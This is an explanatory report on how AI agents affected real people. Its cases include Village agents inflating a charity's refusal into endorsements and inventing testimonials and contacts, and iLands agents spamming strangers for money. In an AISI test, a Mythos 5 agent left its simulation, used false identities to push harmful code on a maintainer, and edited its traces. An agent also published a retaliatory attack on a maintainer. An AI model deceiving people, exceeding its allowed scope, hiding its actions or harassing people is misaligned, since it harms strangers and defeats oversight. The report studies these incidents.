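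The agents work in short sessions and carry a written memory from one to the next. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village Works*, an agent shortens its memory when it gets too long, but keeps it even when the project changes the goal. A note from one session can therefore affect the agent's emails weeks later.

### Two refusals from one charity

In autumn 2025 the project told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that helps people check which benefits they can claim, and four Claude models began emailing charities to promote it. Later, when the goal was to create a popular puzzle game, they wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

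In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's own account, Tekofsky reports that the agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up information. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

Heifer International was the only charity that answered. Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had each written to it, and two different employees wrote back to say no.

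Opus 4.1 understood its refusal correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had declined but had "engaged with our outreach", and that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". Heifer had said only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection process was complex. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, which gave them "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the agents' claims became more and more exaggerated:

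| Agent | What it told other people about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer had tested how fast it loaded, and a senior director had tried it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two more charities were joining |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" |
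| Claude Opus 4.1 | The tool was "Heifer International validated and deploying globally" |

The loading test did happen, but the agent o3 had done it.

### How a reply spreads among agents

The other agents learned of the refusal through the group chat, and their memory carried it into later sessions. Tekofsky found both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof in Opus 4.1's memory, which Opus 4.1 saw every time it wrote an email. She read the agents' written reasoning and found no plan to deceive anyone. She thinks they held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

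The conference agent could do the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose the speaker declines with a friendly remark that the programme looks interesting. One session notes that he "liked the programme", and the next tells a sponsor that he has endorsed it. He would not know, because he heard nothing more after his one polite email. Heifer's employees were in much the same position. Staff at GiveDirectly, the charity that heard about the loading test, could have learned the truth only by asking Heifer. There is no sign that anyone believed or repeated the claim.

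However, the agents also made things up without first receiving a reply. When they promoted the puzzle game, most were accurate at first but began making false claims after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. Its reasoning described the numbers as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", so it apparently included them to persuade people, though it may not have recognised that they were false. Heifer's reply therefore probably didn't cause the exaggeration, but it gave the agents a real organisation's name to use in their claims.

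GPT-5 sent seven emails and also made up endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails. These samples are small, and Tekofsky suspects that GPT-5 would have gone further if it had written more emails.

A false belief can be hard to remove once it is in several agents' memories. While the agents were organising an event earlier that year, o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. Sonnet 3.7 created an empty file with a matching name, and all four agents spent days looking for the missing contacts. In AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a project staff member tells them "categorically" that the list never existed and that they had all copied one agent's mistake into their memories. Several viewers had already told them so. A second email from Heifer might not have worked any better.

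### Thank-you notes on Christmas Day

For Christmas 2025, the project asked the agents to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what happened from the project's public records. Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change he had made, which makes the page show the author's email.

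The agent then took four sessions to send one email, each continuing from the previous session's notes. It entered the address, subject and body in separate sessions and clicked "send" in the fourth, about six minutes after noting that it had found the address. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other well-known programming languages. GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and added that no reply was needed.

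Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. He accused the AI industry of using up the planet while its machines thanked him for simpler software. Programmers discussed the story on two sites, and some blamed Anthropic because the email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", although Anthropic had no part in the experiment.

The email asked Pike for nothing and disclosed that an AI had written it, so better facts or clearer labels would not have prevented his reaction. Willison argues that the project focused on the wrong problem in its earlier account, since agents will obviously make mistakes. He objects to letting them take up strangers' time when no person has decided that doing so is worthwhile.

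Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, responded by telling the agents in their prompt not to send unsolicited emails. He said the project should probably have done this when the agents started writing to charities. He still thought the emails had wasted very little time, but people had reacted more negatively than he expected. Willison at first wanted the project to disable the agents' email accounts instead, then realised that an agent with full use of a computer could sign up for free webmail.

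The main lasting effects of Opus 4.5's message were a public argument and a rule against sending similar messages. Nothing in its notes suggests that it intended either.

### An event that people came to

Agents in the Village have had more success with people who were already interested in them. In May 2025 the project let four agents choose their next goal, and they decided to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. On 18 June, 23 people turned up in Dolores Park in San Francisco, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

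The agents' emails did little to help them find a venue. They wrote to eight places in 26 days, and one negotiation ended when they learned that the venue cost $7,500. They had no money, though o3 had invented a budget. The staff eventually told the agents to pick a park and to find a person to run the event on the day. Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both agreed. Sonnet 3.7 had meanwhile posted the request on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered.

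In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls that Sonnet 3.7 answered her within 15 minutes and promised a step-by-step guide, which never came. She sent it three emails over the next 71 minutes, not realising that the agents had gone offline. She still had no confirmation the next day but decided to go anyway. The agents came back online at six that evening, and the slides with the story on them reached her at 6:08, less than an hour before she had to read them aloud.

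For about a day, Schiavo was preparing to keep a commitment to agents that mostly weren't running. She says she takes her word very seriously, and she knew that other people were looking forward to the event. She also had a free evening, enjoys public speaking and was curious. She had a hunch that it would be useful to have examples of people cooperating earnestly with AI when little was at stake. She works with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, but her decision didn't rest on being sure that the event would make the agents happy. Her reasons were mostly her own aims, which happened to fit the agents' aims.

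Most of the 23 people at the San Francisco event knew Schiavo or were interested in AI safety. They included one of her bosses and her fiancé, and one person had flown in from Texas. An unknown author who invited strangers to hear the same story would probably have drawn fewer people.

The evening also showed that agents can be credited with effects they didn't cause. While the agents were trying and failing to order Schiavo a cheese pizza, a man from a nearby running group offered the audience some spare pizzas. The runners had nothing to do with the event. If nobody had asked where the pizzas came from, they would have looked like the agents' most impressive achievement.

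Later goals produced similar results. In AI Digest's *Research Robots*, agents recruited 39 people for a psychology study in two weeks. They had calculated that they needed 126, and then discovered that they had left out the experimental condition, so the participants' answers couldn't be used to test anything. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a summary written by Claude, 13 people signed up to pick up litter in 2026. One outsider, using the name bearsharktopus-dev, cleaned a park in Philadelphia after reading the agents' articles and then organised her own group. If the summary is right, this is a clear case of the agents' writing affecting people indirectly, since members of her group may never have heard from an agent.

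Newer models have not always raised more money. The first agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025. After 371 days of the Village, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported that a 2026 campaign for Doctors Without Borders had raised $115 from three supporters. The campaigns differed in too many ways to compare the models. For example, human viewers could talk to the agents during the first campaign and often helped them when they got stuck.

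### iLands and agents that need money

In September 2026 journalists and academics began complaining about emails from a much larger group of agents. They came from iLands, a platform where people create agents with names, personalities and lasting memories. Everything an agent does there uses credits called tokens. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the system in a post that the journalist Ernie Smith shared (Smith (2026)). A thousand tokens are worth about a dollar. A new agent gets between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, which last 13 to 43 days at the average rate of about 230 a day.

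An agent whose balance reaches zero enters "Deep Rest", from which more tokens can wake it. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in that state when Tang wrote, and he said the company was covering much of the agents' costs. Some of the emails made the situation seem more desperate than this. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026), an agent called Yun, whose profile picture resembles a child, tells the magazine Futurism that it has had no orders in 26 days and that looking for work is "a survival mechanic for me". It was trying to earn $20, enough to keep an average agent running for almost three months.

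Most of the agents offered a service in exchange for money. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists offers to fact-check an article for $20, to describe what surveillance cameras had recorded, and to explain what an AI agent is. Smith, who writes about the history of the internet, received over a dozen pitches in three days, mostly for about $25. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), he points out that he is a freelancer, so the agents were asking him to pay for the kind of work he does for a living.

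Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some way. Tang apologised to him and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". Koebler confirmed that the company had added an unsubscribe option. The company also said it was looking into limits on how many agents could email the same person.

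Tang's statement may well be true, but it comes from the company and explains less than it seems to. iLands gave its agents email addresses and a balance that shrinks with everything they do, and encouraged them to earn their own living. That gives an agent a reason to write to strangers even if nobody tells it to. A single agent can have a similar reason. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces an email from an agent that had been given $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. Its operator could have set that target without ever thinking of Schneier.

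It is also possible that no agent was pestering Sebo. If 40 agents each look for someone who might sympathise with an AI, many of them will find the same professor, and each may send him one polite email. Together the emails burden him, though no agent planned that.

### The people who paid

A few recipients did respond. iLands advertises several successes on its website, including a $25 payment for a history of a railway tunnel and a $105 contract to help a business show up in local searches. One agent, Pip, wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin and, by the company's account, got a reply and a paid commission. Another wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter. The company has an incentive to choose its best examples, and the page doesn't give the number of emails its agents sent.

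Pip's email also affected people Pip never wrote to. Shevlin's post about it got 1.19 million views. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, describes seeing the post and emailing Pip. He never heard back, and suspects somebody spammed Pip and used up its tokens. Soon another iLands agent, Sarah Kelly, offered him an article about what it costs to be an agent. He paid $5 for it and $3 more for an extended version.

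Pip apparently gained nothing from Bronsdon's interest. Bronsdon had his own reason to pay, since he wanted to publish something about a subject that intrigued him. Sarah Kelly's offer may have had nothing to do with Pip. Bronsdon asked a third agent, which had offered him theme music for $25, whether it had seen his reply to Shevlin. It had found him in a podcast directory.

### Which response rates can be calculated

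A response rate needs a count of messages delivered and a count of replies, and few of these cases have both.

| Messages | Number sent | Known responses |
|---|---|---|
| Village emails to charities and games media, 2025 | About 300 attempted, a few dozen delivered | Two refusals, both from Heifer |
| Village emails to venues, 2025 | 8 | At least one negotiation, no booking |
| Village emails to people who had signed up for the event | 2 | Both agreed to help |
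| Village thank-you emails, Christmas 2025 | At least 4 | One public complaint |
| iLands emails, 2026 | Unknown | Some replies and a few paid jobs |

For the first row, two replies to 300 attempts is 0.7%, but the attempts include emails to invented addresses, which nobody could have answered. If "a few dozen" delivered emails means 36, the reply rate is 5.6%, and for anything between 24 and 60 it is between 3% and 8%. Even this is rough, because the delivered emails include those to journalists and podcast hosts, and Tekofsky doesn't report whether any of them replied. No charities agreed to use the tool.

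The two people asked to help at the event both agreed, but they had already signed up to come. Similarly, in the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

Nobody outside iLands can calculate what share of its agents' emails lead to paid jobs. Ten jobs would be 1% of a thousand emails and 0.001% of a million. Kgomo, who received one of the pitches, writes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that examples from people's inboxes prove that agents' emails reach real people, but don't show how many people got one, how often the agents followed up or how many recipients were pleased. The complaints are also hard to add up. favour_ilands, an iLands agent, notes in the post *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* that Smith's article counts his emails over two days in one place, three days in another and three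 hours in a third.

### Whether volume and better models will matter

Most of the evidence suggests that people ignore such emails. The Village's poverty campaign persuaded no charity, Yun got no orders, and one of the story tips Koebler received from an iLands agent was that "almost nobody's buying".

But an agent can be ignored far more often than a person and still cover its costs. In the article that Bronsdon bought, Sarah Kelly puts the cost of a short reply at about ten tokens, or one cent. If a pitch costs twenty times as much because the agent has to read about the recipient first, a $20 job would pay for 100 pitches, and the agent would break even if 1% of recipients bought. A human freelancer who spent 15 minutes on each pitch would have to work 25 hours to get the same job.

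The number of senders is also growing. iLands reported 77,508 active agents on 23 October, nearly three times the figure in the post by Tang that Smith shared. If each agent wrote to one stranger a week and only one recipient in a thousand did what the agent asked, about 78 people would comply each week.

Agents have become better at getting their emails delivered. In autumn 2025 the Village's agents guessed most of the addresses they wrote to, and perhaps 12% of their emails arrived. By Christmas a newer model could look up a real address in a few minutes. An agent whose emails all arrived would reach about eight times as many people, even if it were no more persuasive. Agents have also become better at choosing recipients. The founder of DB Pro, a small software company, mentioned his product in an online thread with more than a thousand comments. Two agents found the comment, read his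 website and wrote to him about it.

Kgomo thinks this makes the problem worse for recipients. He can reject an irrelevant pitch after half a sentence, but the one he received made a specific criticism of his project, and he had to think about whether the criticism was right.

Still, responses are unlikely to grow as fast as the number of emails. Sebo's time is limited, so if he would answer two such emails in a week, he will probably still answer about two when he gets 40. Novelty also helped the early agents. Schiavo and Bronsdon both say they were curious to see what would happen, and few people will be as curious about their fiftieth email from an agent. If a company's agents all write from its domain, as iLands' agents did, recipients can block that domain, but this won't stop an agent that opens its own webmail account.

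Response rates also leave out the time people spend on emails they don't answer. If Sebo spent 30 seconds deciding to ignore each of his 40 emails, he lost 20 minutes that week. At that rate, 77,508 emails a week would take about 646 hours of people's time, or roughly eight hours for every person who did what an agent asked.

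## Incident reports of agents pressing individuals

An agent looking for any buyer can email a thousand strangers and move on from those who ignore it, but it can't do that when one particular person has the power to refuse what it needs. In 2026, two agents each dealt with such a person, a maintainer of open-source software, which anyone may read, use and offer to improve. One agent invented people to argue for its code, and the other published an attack on the man who had rejected its code.

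Strangers improve open-source software by proposing changes, called pull requests. A change doesn't affect users until a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, approves it.

### Invented supporters for a harmful change

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what new models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went outside the simulation and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

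Most of the 19 belonged to one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get harmful code into a public project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

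The agent also tried to persuade people directly to run harmful code. One member of the public suspected the code was harmful and opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI ended every run within an hour of raising the alarm, but that would not have removed the harmful code if the maintainer had already approved it. Suppose the maintainer had approved the change on Monday 27 July, and 500 people a day updated their copies of the software. By Tuesday, when AISI stopped the agents, about 500 people would have had the harmful code. The total would have kept rising by 500 a day until somebody found and removed the code, and everyone who already had it would still have needed to hear about the problem and update again.

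Those people would have installed the code because they trusted the maintainer, without ever dealing with the agent or its invented supporters. When the conference volunteer passes a request on to friends, each friend can think it over. But here one person makes a single decision, and software then makes exact copies of the code.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to solve its assigned challenge. If so, it needed the code to work before its run ended and had nothing to gain from people who updated in August. Any harm to them would have been a side effect, like the untreated appendicitis in the sealed-room example.

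One agent posted messages on a public website offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Agents in later runs found the messages and used what it had left. Stopping the first agent did not prevent this, because the messages were still online.

### How much the test itself was to blame

AISI had made this sort of behaviour unusually easy. It gave the agents open access to the internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave real people alone, an instruction it says earlier models hadn't clearly needed.

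The task also contained a mistake. In a number of runs, the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits, which gave it an obvious reason to do so. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

AISI describes its evidence on what the agent took to be real as mixed. A model told to break into a simulated network might well treat a maintainer it finds online as part of the exercise. AISI writes in its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), that the activity was directed at what were, "in practice, real people". Whether the agent understood this matters a good deal for judging its intentions, but much less to the maintainer, who would have received the same messages either way. An agent that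 mistakes real people for characters in a test is also not safe to leave with an email account.

AISI could clean up fairly thoroughly because it had transcripts of every run and could work out whom the agents had approached. It told GitHub, where the agents had been active, and worked with it to remove what they had left there and notify the users they had interacted with. AISI also contacted the other affected parties. The maintainer's refusal helped too, because if the code had gone out to users, AISI would have been looking for people whose names appeared in none of its transcripts.

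### An attack on the maintainer who said no

The other agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, was operating outside any laboratory five months earlier. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people set up an agent with its own accounts and leave it working. In February 2026 it sent a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was meant for human contributors.

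In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and that he had set this task aside for beginners. He had found the possible improvement himself, and it took him longer to write it up than it would have taken to make the change. He thinks that effort is worthwhile when it teaches somebody how to contribute, but wasted on an agent.

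The agent responded by going through Shambaugh's past contributions and publishing a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice. It then linked to the post from the closed request. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent objected that matplotlib had accepted a change by Shambaugh that made some code 25% faster, while he had closed the agent's own change, which cut a running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The maintainers later decided that the gain from the agent's change depended too much on the machine to be worth having, and they would have rejected the change whoever had written it.

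The second post is unusual evidence because it states what the agent was trying to do. Rathbun listed "Made it a permanent public record" among the things it had done. Its next steps were to watch whether Shambaugh responded, to consider appealing to the other maintainers, and to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". Taken at face value, the post shows that the agent intended its message to have lasting effects.

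The agent's account may not be fully accurate, because the agent wrote it after the attack, and a language model asked to blog about a quarrel can easily produce the motives that such blogs usually contain. Without the full set-up, nobody can rerun the agent to test whether the post's permanence affected the agent's decision to write it.

### The operator's account

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" and said they wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the statement Shambaugh reprints, the operator says they told the agent to fix bugs and blog often about its work, then mostly left it alone. When it reported a comment on a pull request, they usually answered "you respond,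 dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. When the agent told them people were objecting, they replied only that it should act more professionally.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality, which the agent read at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It also included an instruction not to be an asshole, and it contained no instruction to attack anybody. Some lines look like a person's writing and others like a model's. The agent was allowed to edit the file, so it may have written part of its own personality.

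Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. One of his main reasons is that the agent was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This makes it very unlikely that a person typed everything, but the operator could have messaged the agent at any point, and no outsider has seen the logs. Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* criticized coverage of the case as too credulous.

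Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent started it, because an operator who can easily order such an attack is as worrying as an agent that starts one. That seems right for anyone who might be the next target. But the difference matters for deciding whose aim people went on to serve. If the operator ordered the attack, the wish for a permanent record may have been a person's, with the agent only writing it down.

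### What readers and reporters did next

Shambaugh spent hours on the day the attack appeared drafting a blog post in reply, hoping to get an accurate version to people quickly. About a quarter of the comments he saw still sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to the agent's post and not to his. That figure is his own impression, and some of those commenters probably already believed that projects should judge code without asking who wrote it. The comments are fairly good evidence that people took up the agent's case, but much weaker evidence that the agent changed their minds.

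The technology site Ars Technica then published an article containing several quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written or said. His site blocks AI tools, and he guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotes and that the chatbot had made them up when it couldn't open the page. One of the false quotations warned that false content about a person could become "part of a persistent public record".

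Ars Technica retracted the article and its editor apologised. The reporter later said he had inadvertently used an AI paraphrase as Shambaugh's own words, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh*, a page in a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Ars Technica at first said only that the story "did not meet our standards", and Shambaugh reports that some people took this to mean that the attack itself was in doubt. He asked the site to put the article back up, marked with the reason for its retraction. Other studies have tested whether corrections generally reach the people who saw the original.

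Later accounts introduced smaller distortions. Longterm Wiki's *Gatekeeping in Open Source*, which appears to be an automatic summary of the agent's attack, describes it as a case study of gatekeeping with Shambaugh as the main example. The same entry lists the content as unavailable, so the summary seems to be based on little more than the attack's title. Months later, Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* told the story to actuaries in Shambaugh's favour, but wrongly attributed the rule about human contributors to GitHub instead of matplotlib.

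The agent published an apology within the same 59 hours but left the attack online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the machines the agent ran on, and that a notice on its profile stated it would stop all activity. Deleting those machines would not by itself remove a post the agent had already published on GitHub's servers.

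By then, Shambaugh wanted a public record, so he asked GitHub to keep the agent's account. This makes sense because people who had read the attack would still remember it, and without the original they couldn't check his version of events against the agent's.

The agent got a permanent record, but a very different one from the one it had described. Shambaugh probably did more than anyone to spread the story. He wanted to defend himself and warn others, while the reporters wanted a good story. The commenters who took the agent's side came closest to advancing its aim, but even they didn't get its code accepted.

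### One refusal ended the matter and the other did not

Each agent wanted a maintainer to accept its code, and both maintainers refused. The consequences differed because the agents used people in different ways.

| | AISI's test | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent aim | To solve the challenge | To get its code accepted and leave a lasting record of the refusal |
| What the maintainer did | Refused the code | Refused the code, then answered the attack in public |
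| Who else responded | A member of the public who examined the code safely | Commenters, reporters and the operator |
| What lasted | Messages and accounts that later agents reused | The attack, the coverage of it and what readers believed |
| What people could remove | Material on GitHub | The agent, and the attack if its operator or GitHub had chosen to |

In AISI's test, the harmful code could reach the project's users only through the maintainer, so a single refusal protected all of them. Shambaugh had the same power over matplotlib's code and used it. But he had no such power over his reputation, because nobody needed his approval to read the post or believe it. An agent that wants to punish someone can address other people directly, without having to persuade its target as it would to get permission.

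The cases also differ in who could trace the effects. AISI knew which messages its agents had sent, but Shambaugh had to search the internet for comments about himself. He will never know whether a future employer saw the attack and rejected him because of it without telling him.

AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, which may be true of harmful code backed by false identities. But if the operator didn't direct the attack in the Shambaugh case, it shows that an agent in ordinary use can put heavy pressure on a maintainer without AISI's unusual settings.

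### What these reports can and cannot establish

Since July 2026, AISI's transcripts of one well-documented case have shown that a current model can deceive a real person over several days to finish a task, without being told to. Scientific American reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 episode the clearest example it had seen of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person.

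A case can't show how often something happens unless we also know how often it didn't happen. AISI is unusual in reporting both.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Still, these runs don't show that Mythos 5 acts against real people a fifth of the time in general. They all involved the same kind of challenge, with filters off and sometimes with faulty instructions. They also weren't independent, since later agents found and used what an earlier one had left. If one agent's messages drew several others into the same behaviour, the nine runs contain much less information than nine separate decisions would. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

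Nobody has even this much information about agents like MJ Rathbun. Suppose maintainers closed 1,000 pull requests from agents in February, and one agent in a hundred retaliated. There would be ten attacks, the same number as if maintainers had closed 100,000 and one agent in ten thousand had retaliated. If one target in ten went public, newspapers would carry a single story in either case, although the risk from turning an agent down would be a hundred times greater in the first.

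Attacks that become public are unlikely to be typical. This one involved a named victim, an AI agent acting in apparent retaliation and, within days, a second scandal at a well-known news site. Shambaugh also describes himself as unusually well prepared. He had recognised the author as an AI, so he didn't fear a violent stranger. He had been following OpenClaw, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. A maintainer without his time or knowledge might have said nothing, and the attack would then have gone unreported.

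Heavy coverage can also make one person's account look like many. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists six reports of the attack. Four are Shambaugh's own posts, one is Ars Technica's retraction, and one is a news article. The database has a separate entry for the invented quotations, so someone counting entries would find two incidents, even though only one agent attacked one man.

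Detection is also selective. The agents in AISI's test began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it reviewed the other runs only after that alarm. If the agent had pressed the maintainer without producing unusual traffic, AISI might have treated the whole test as routine. It is now auditing its earlier tests for behaviour it may have missed.

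Pressure that works is especially hard to detect. A maintainer who believed the invented supporters would have approved the code and had nothing to report, at least until somebody found out what the code did. Both maintainers held firm, but we can't conclude that people usually do, because we are least likely to hear about the cases in which they gave in.

Milder pressure may never appear in a database. Suppose the conference agent sends the volunteer five increasingly urgent messages in a week and tells her that everyone is counting on her. She gives up a weekend with her family to make the calls. She might complain to a friend, but she wouldn't call it an AI incident. Hardly anyone tracks such cases, though they could easily be far more common than published attacks.

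Dramatic stories make the danger seem larger than it is, and undetected cases make it seem smaller, but there is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out. To estimate the real rate, researchers would need a random sample of sessions in which a person refused an agent something, and a record of what the agent did next. The companies that run agents have many of the necessary logs. AISI's audit will cover only agents that AISI was testing.

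## Campaigns by users on behalf of AI models

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh shut it down within a week. OpenAI had far more trouble retiring GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because thousands of users objected.

### The retirement that took two attempts

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and withdrew several older models. The next day, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum.

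OpenAI gave way after 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, or after a few days, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". Paying customers could keep the model, and OpenAI would watch how many of them used it before deciding when to retire it.

In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, published on 29 January 2026, OpenAI said that some of these customers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said that newer models now offered what they had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February, though business customers could use it inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April and software developers could still connect to it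 (OpenAI, 2026).

The first and final retirements were 190 days apart, so the protest delayed OpenAI's decision by about six months. OpenAI says the feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 0.1% figure is a poor guide to how many people wanted the old model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

Customers also had ordinary grounds for complaint during those six months. In September, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through, regardless of which model the user had picked. In a Chinese-language press release, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發*, the #keep4o community alleges that Altman said on 29 October that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o. Three months later, OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice that it was retiring the model.

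### What the campaigners wrote

The campaign took its name from the hashtag #keep4o. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 Japanese and English posts from the first two days and found that users often described the model as a trusted partner or an AI boyfriend. Other users complained mainly about broken workflows, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

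*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025 to measure how common each complaint was. Two researchers marked which of ten categories applied to each post, and they agreed closely. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with 6% counted in both groups. Most posts fitted none of the categories.

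Lai also searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice. Of the 72 posts that plainly described OpenAI as removing a choice or forcing a change, 31% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the others. The 72 posts were not detectably more likely to express grief. Users can resent losing a product they pay for without being fond of the model, and this resentment seems to have been a separate source of anger.

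Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu wrote definitions for the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, to sort the posts. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
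| The model's style or the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help or a shared history of working together | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The exact figures are uncertain because Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on 200 posts with one human reader, and has not yet checked the sorting of demands this way.

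Those demands are the closest measure in the data of how many people were campaigning for the model's own sake. About 22% of the classifiable posts wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 20% wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 6% made a claim about rights or welfare, a category that includes the welfare of both people and AI. Few people said they were thinking of the model's interests, though some who wrote only "bring it back" may have been.

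Both studies also overrepresent people who post a lot. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, or about ten posts each. The #keep4o community ran its own survey of 604 people and presents GPT-4o as an important aid for disabled users. That may well be true of many who answered, but a survey run by a campaign is likely to attract people who agree with it.

### A model can be hard to retire without resisting

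Even if GPT-4o had met every formal requirement for shutdown, OpenAI would still have hesitated to shut it down because its customers were angry. Similarly, the conference charity's treasurer might hesitate to let down a speaker and two stewards.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. This doesn't require the model to aim at anything beyond the conversation. If training favours replies that people enjoy, people may grow attached to the model as a side effect, and their attachment can matter months later even though no reward ever depended on it.

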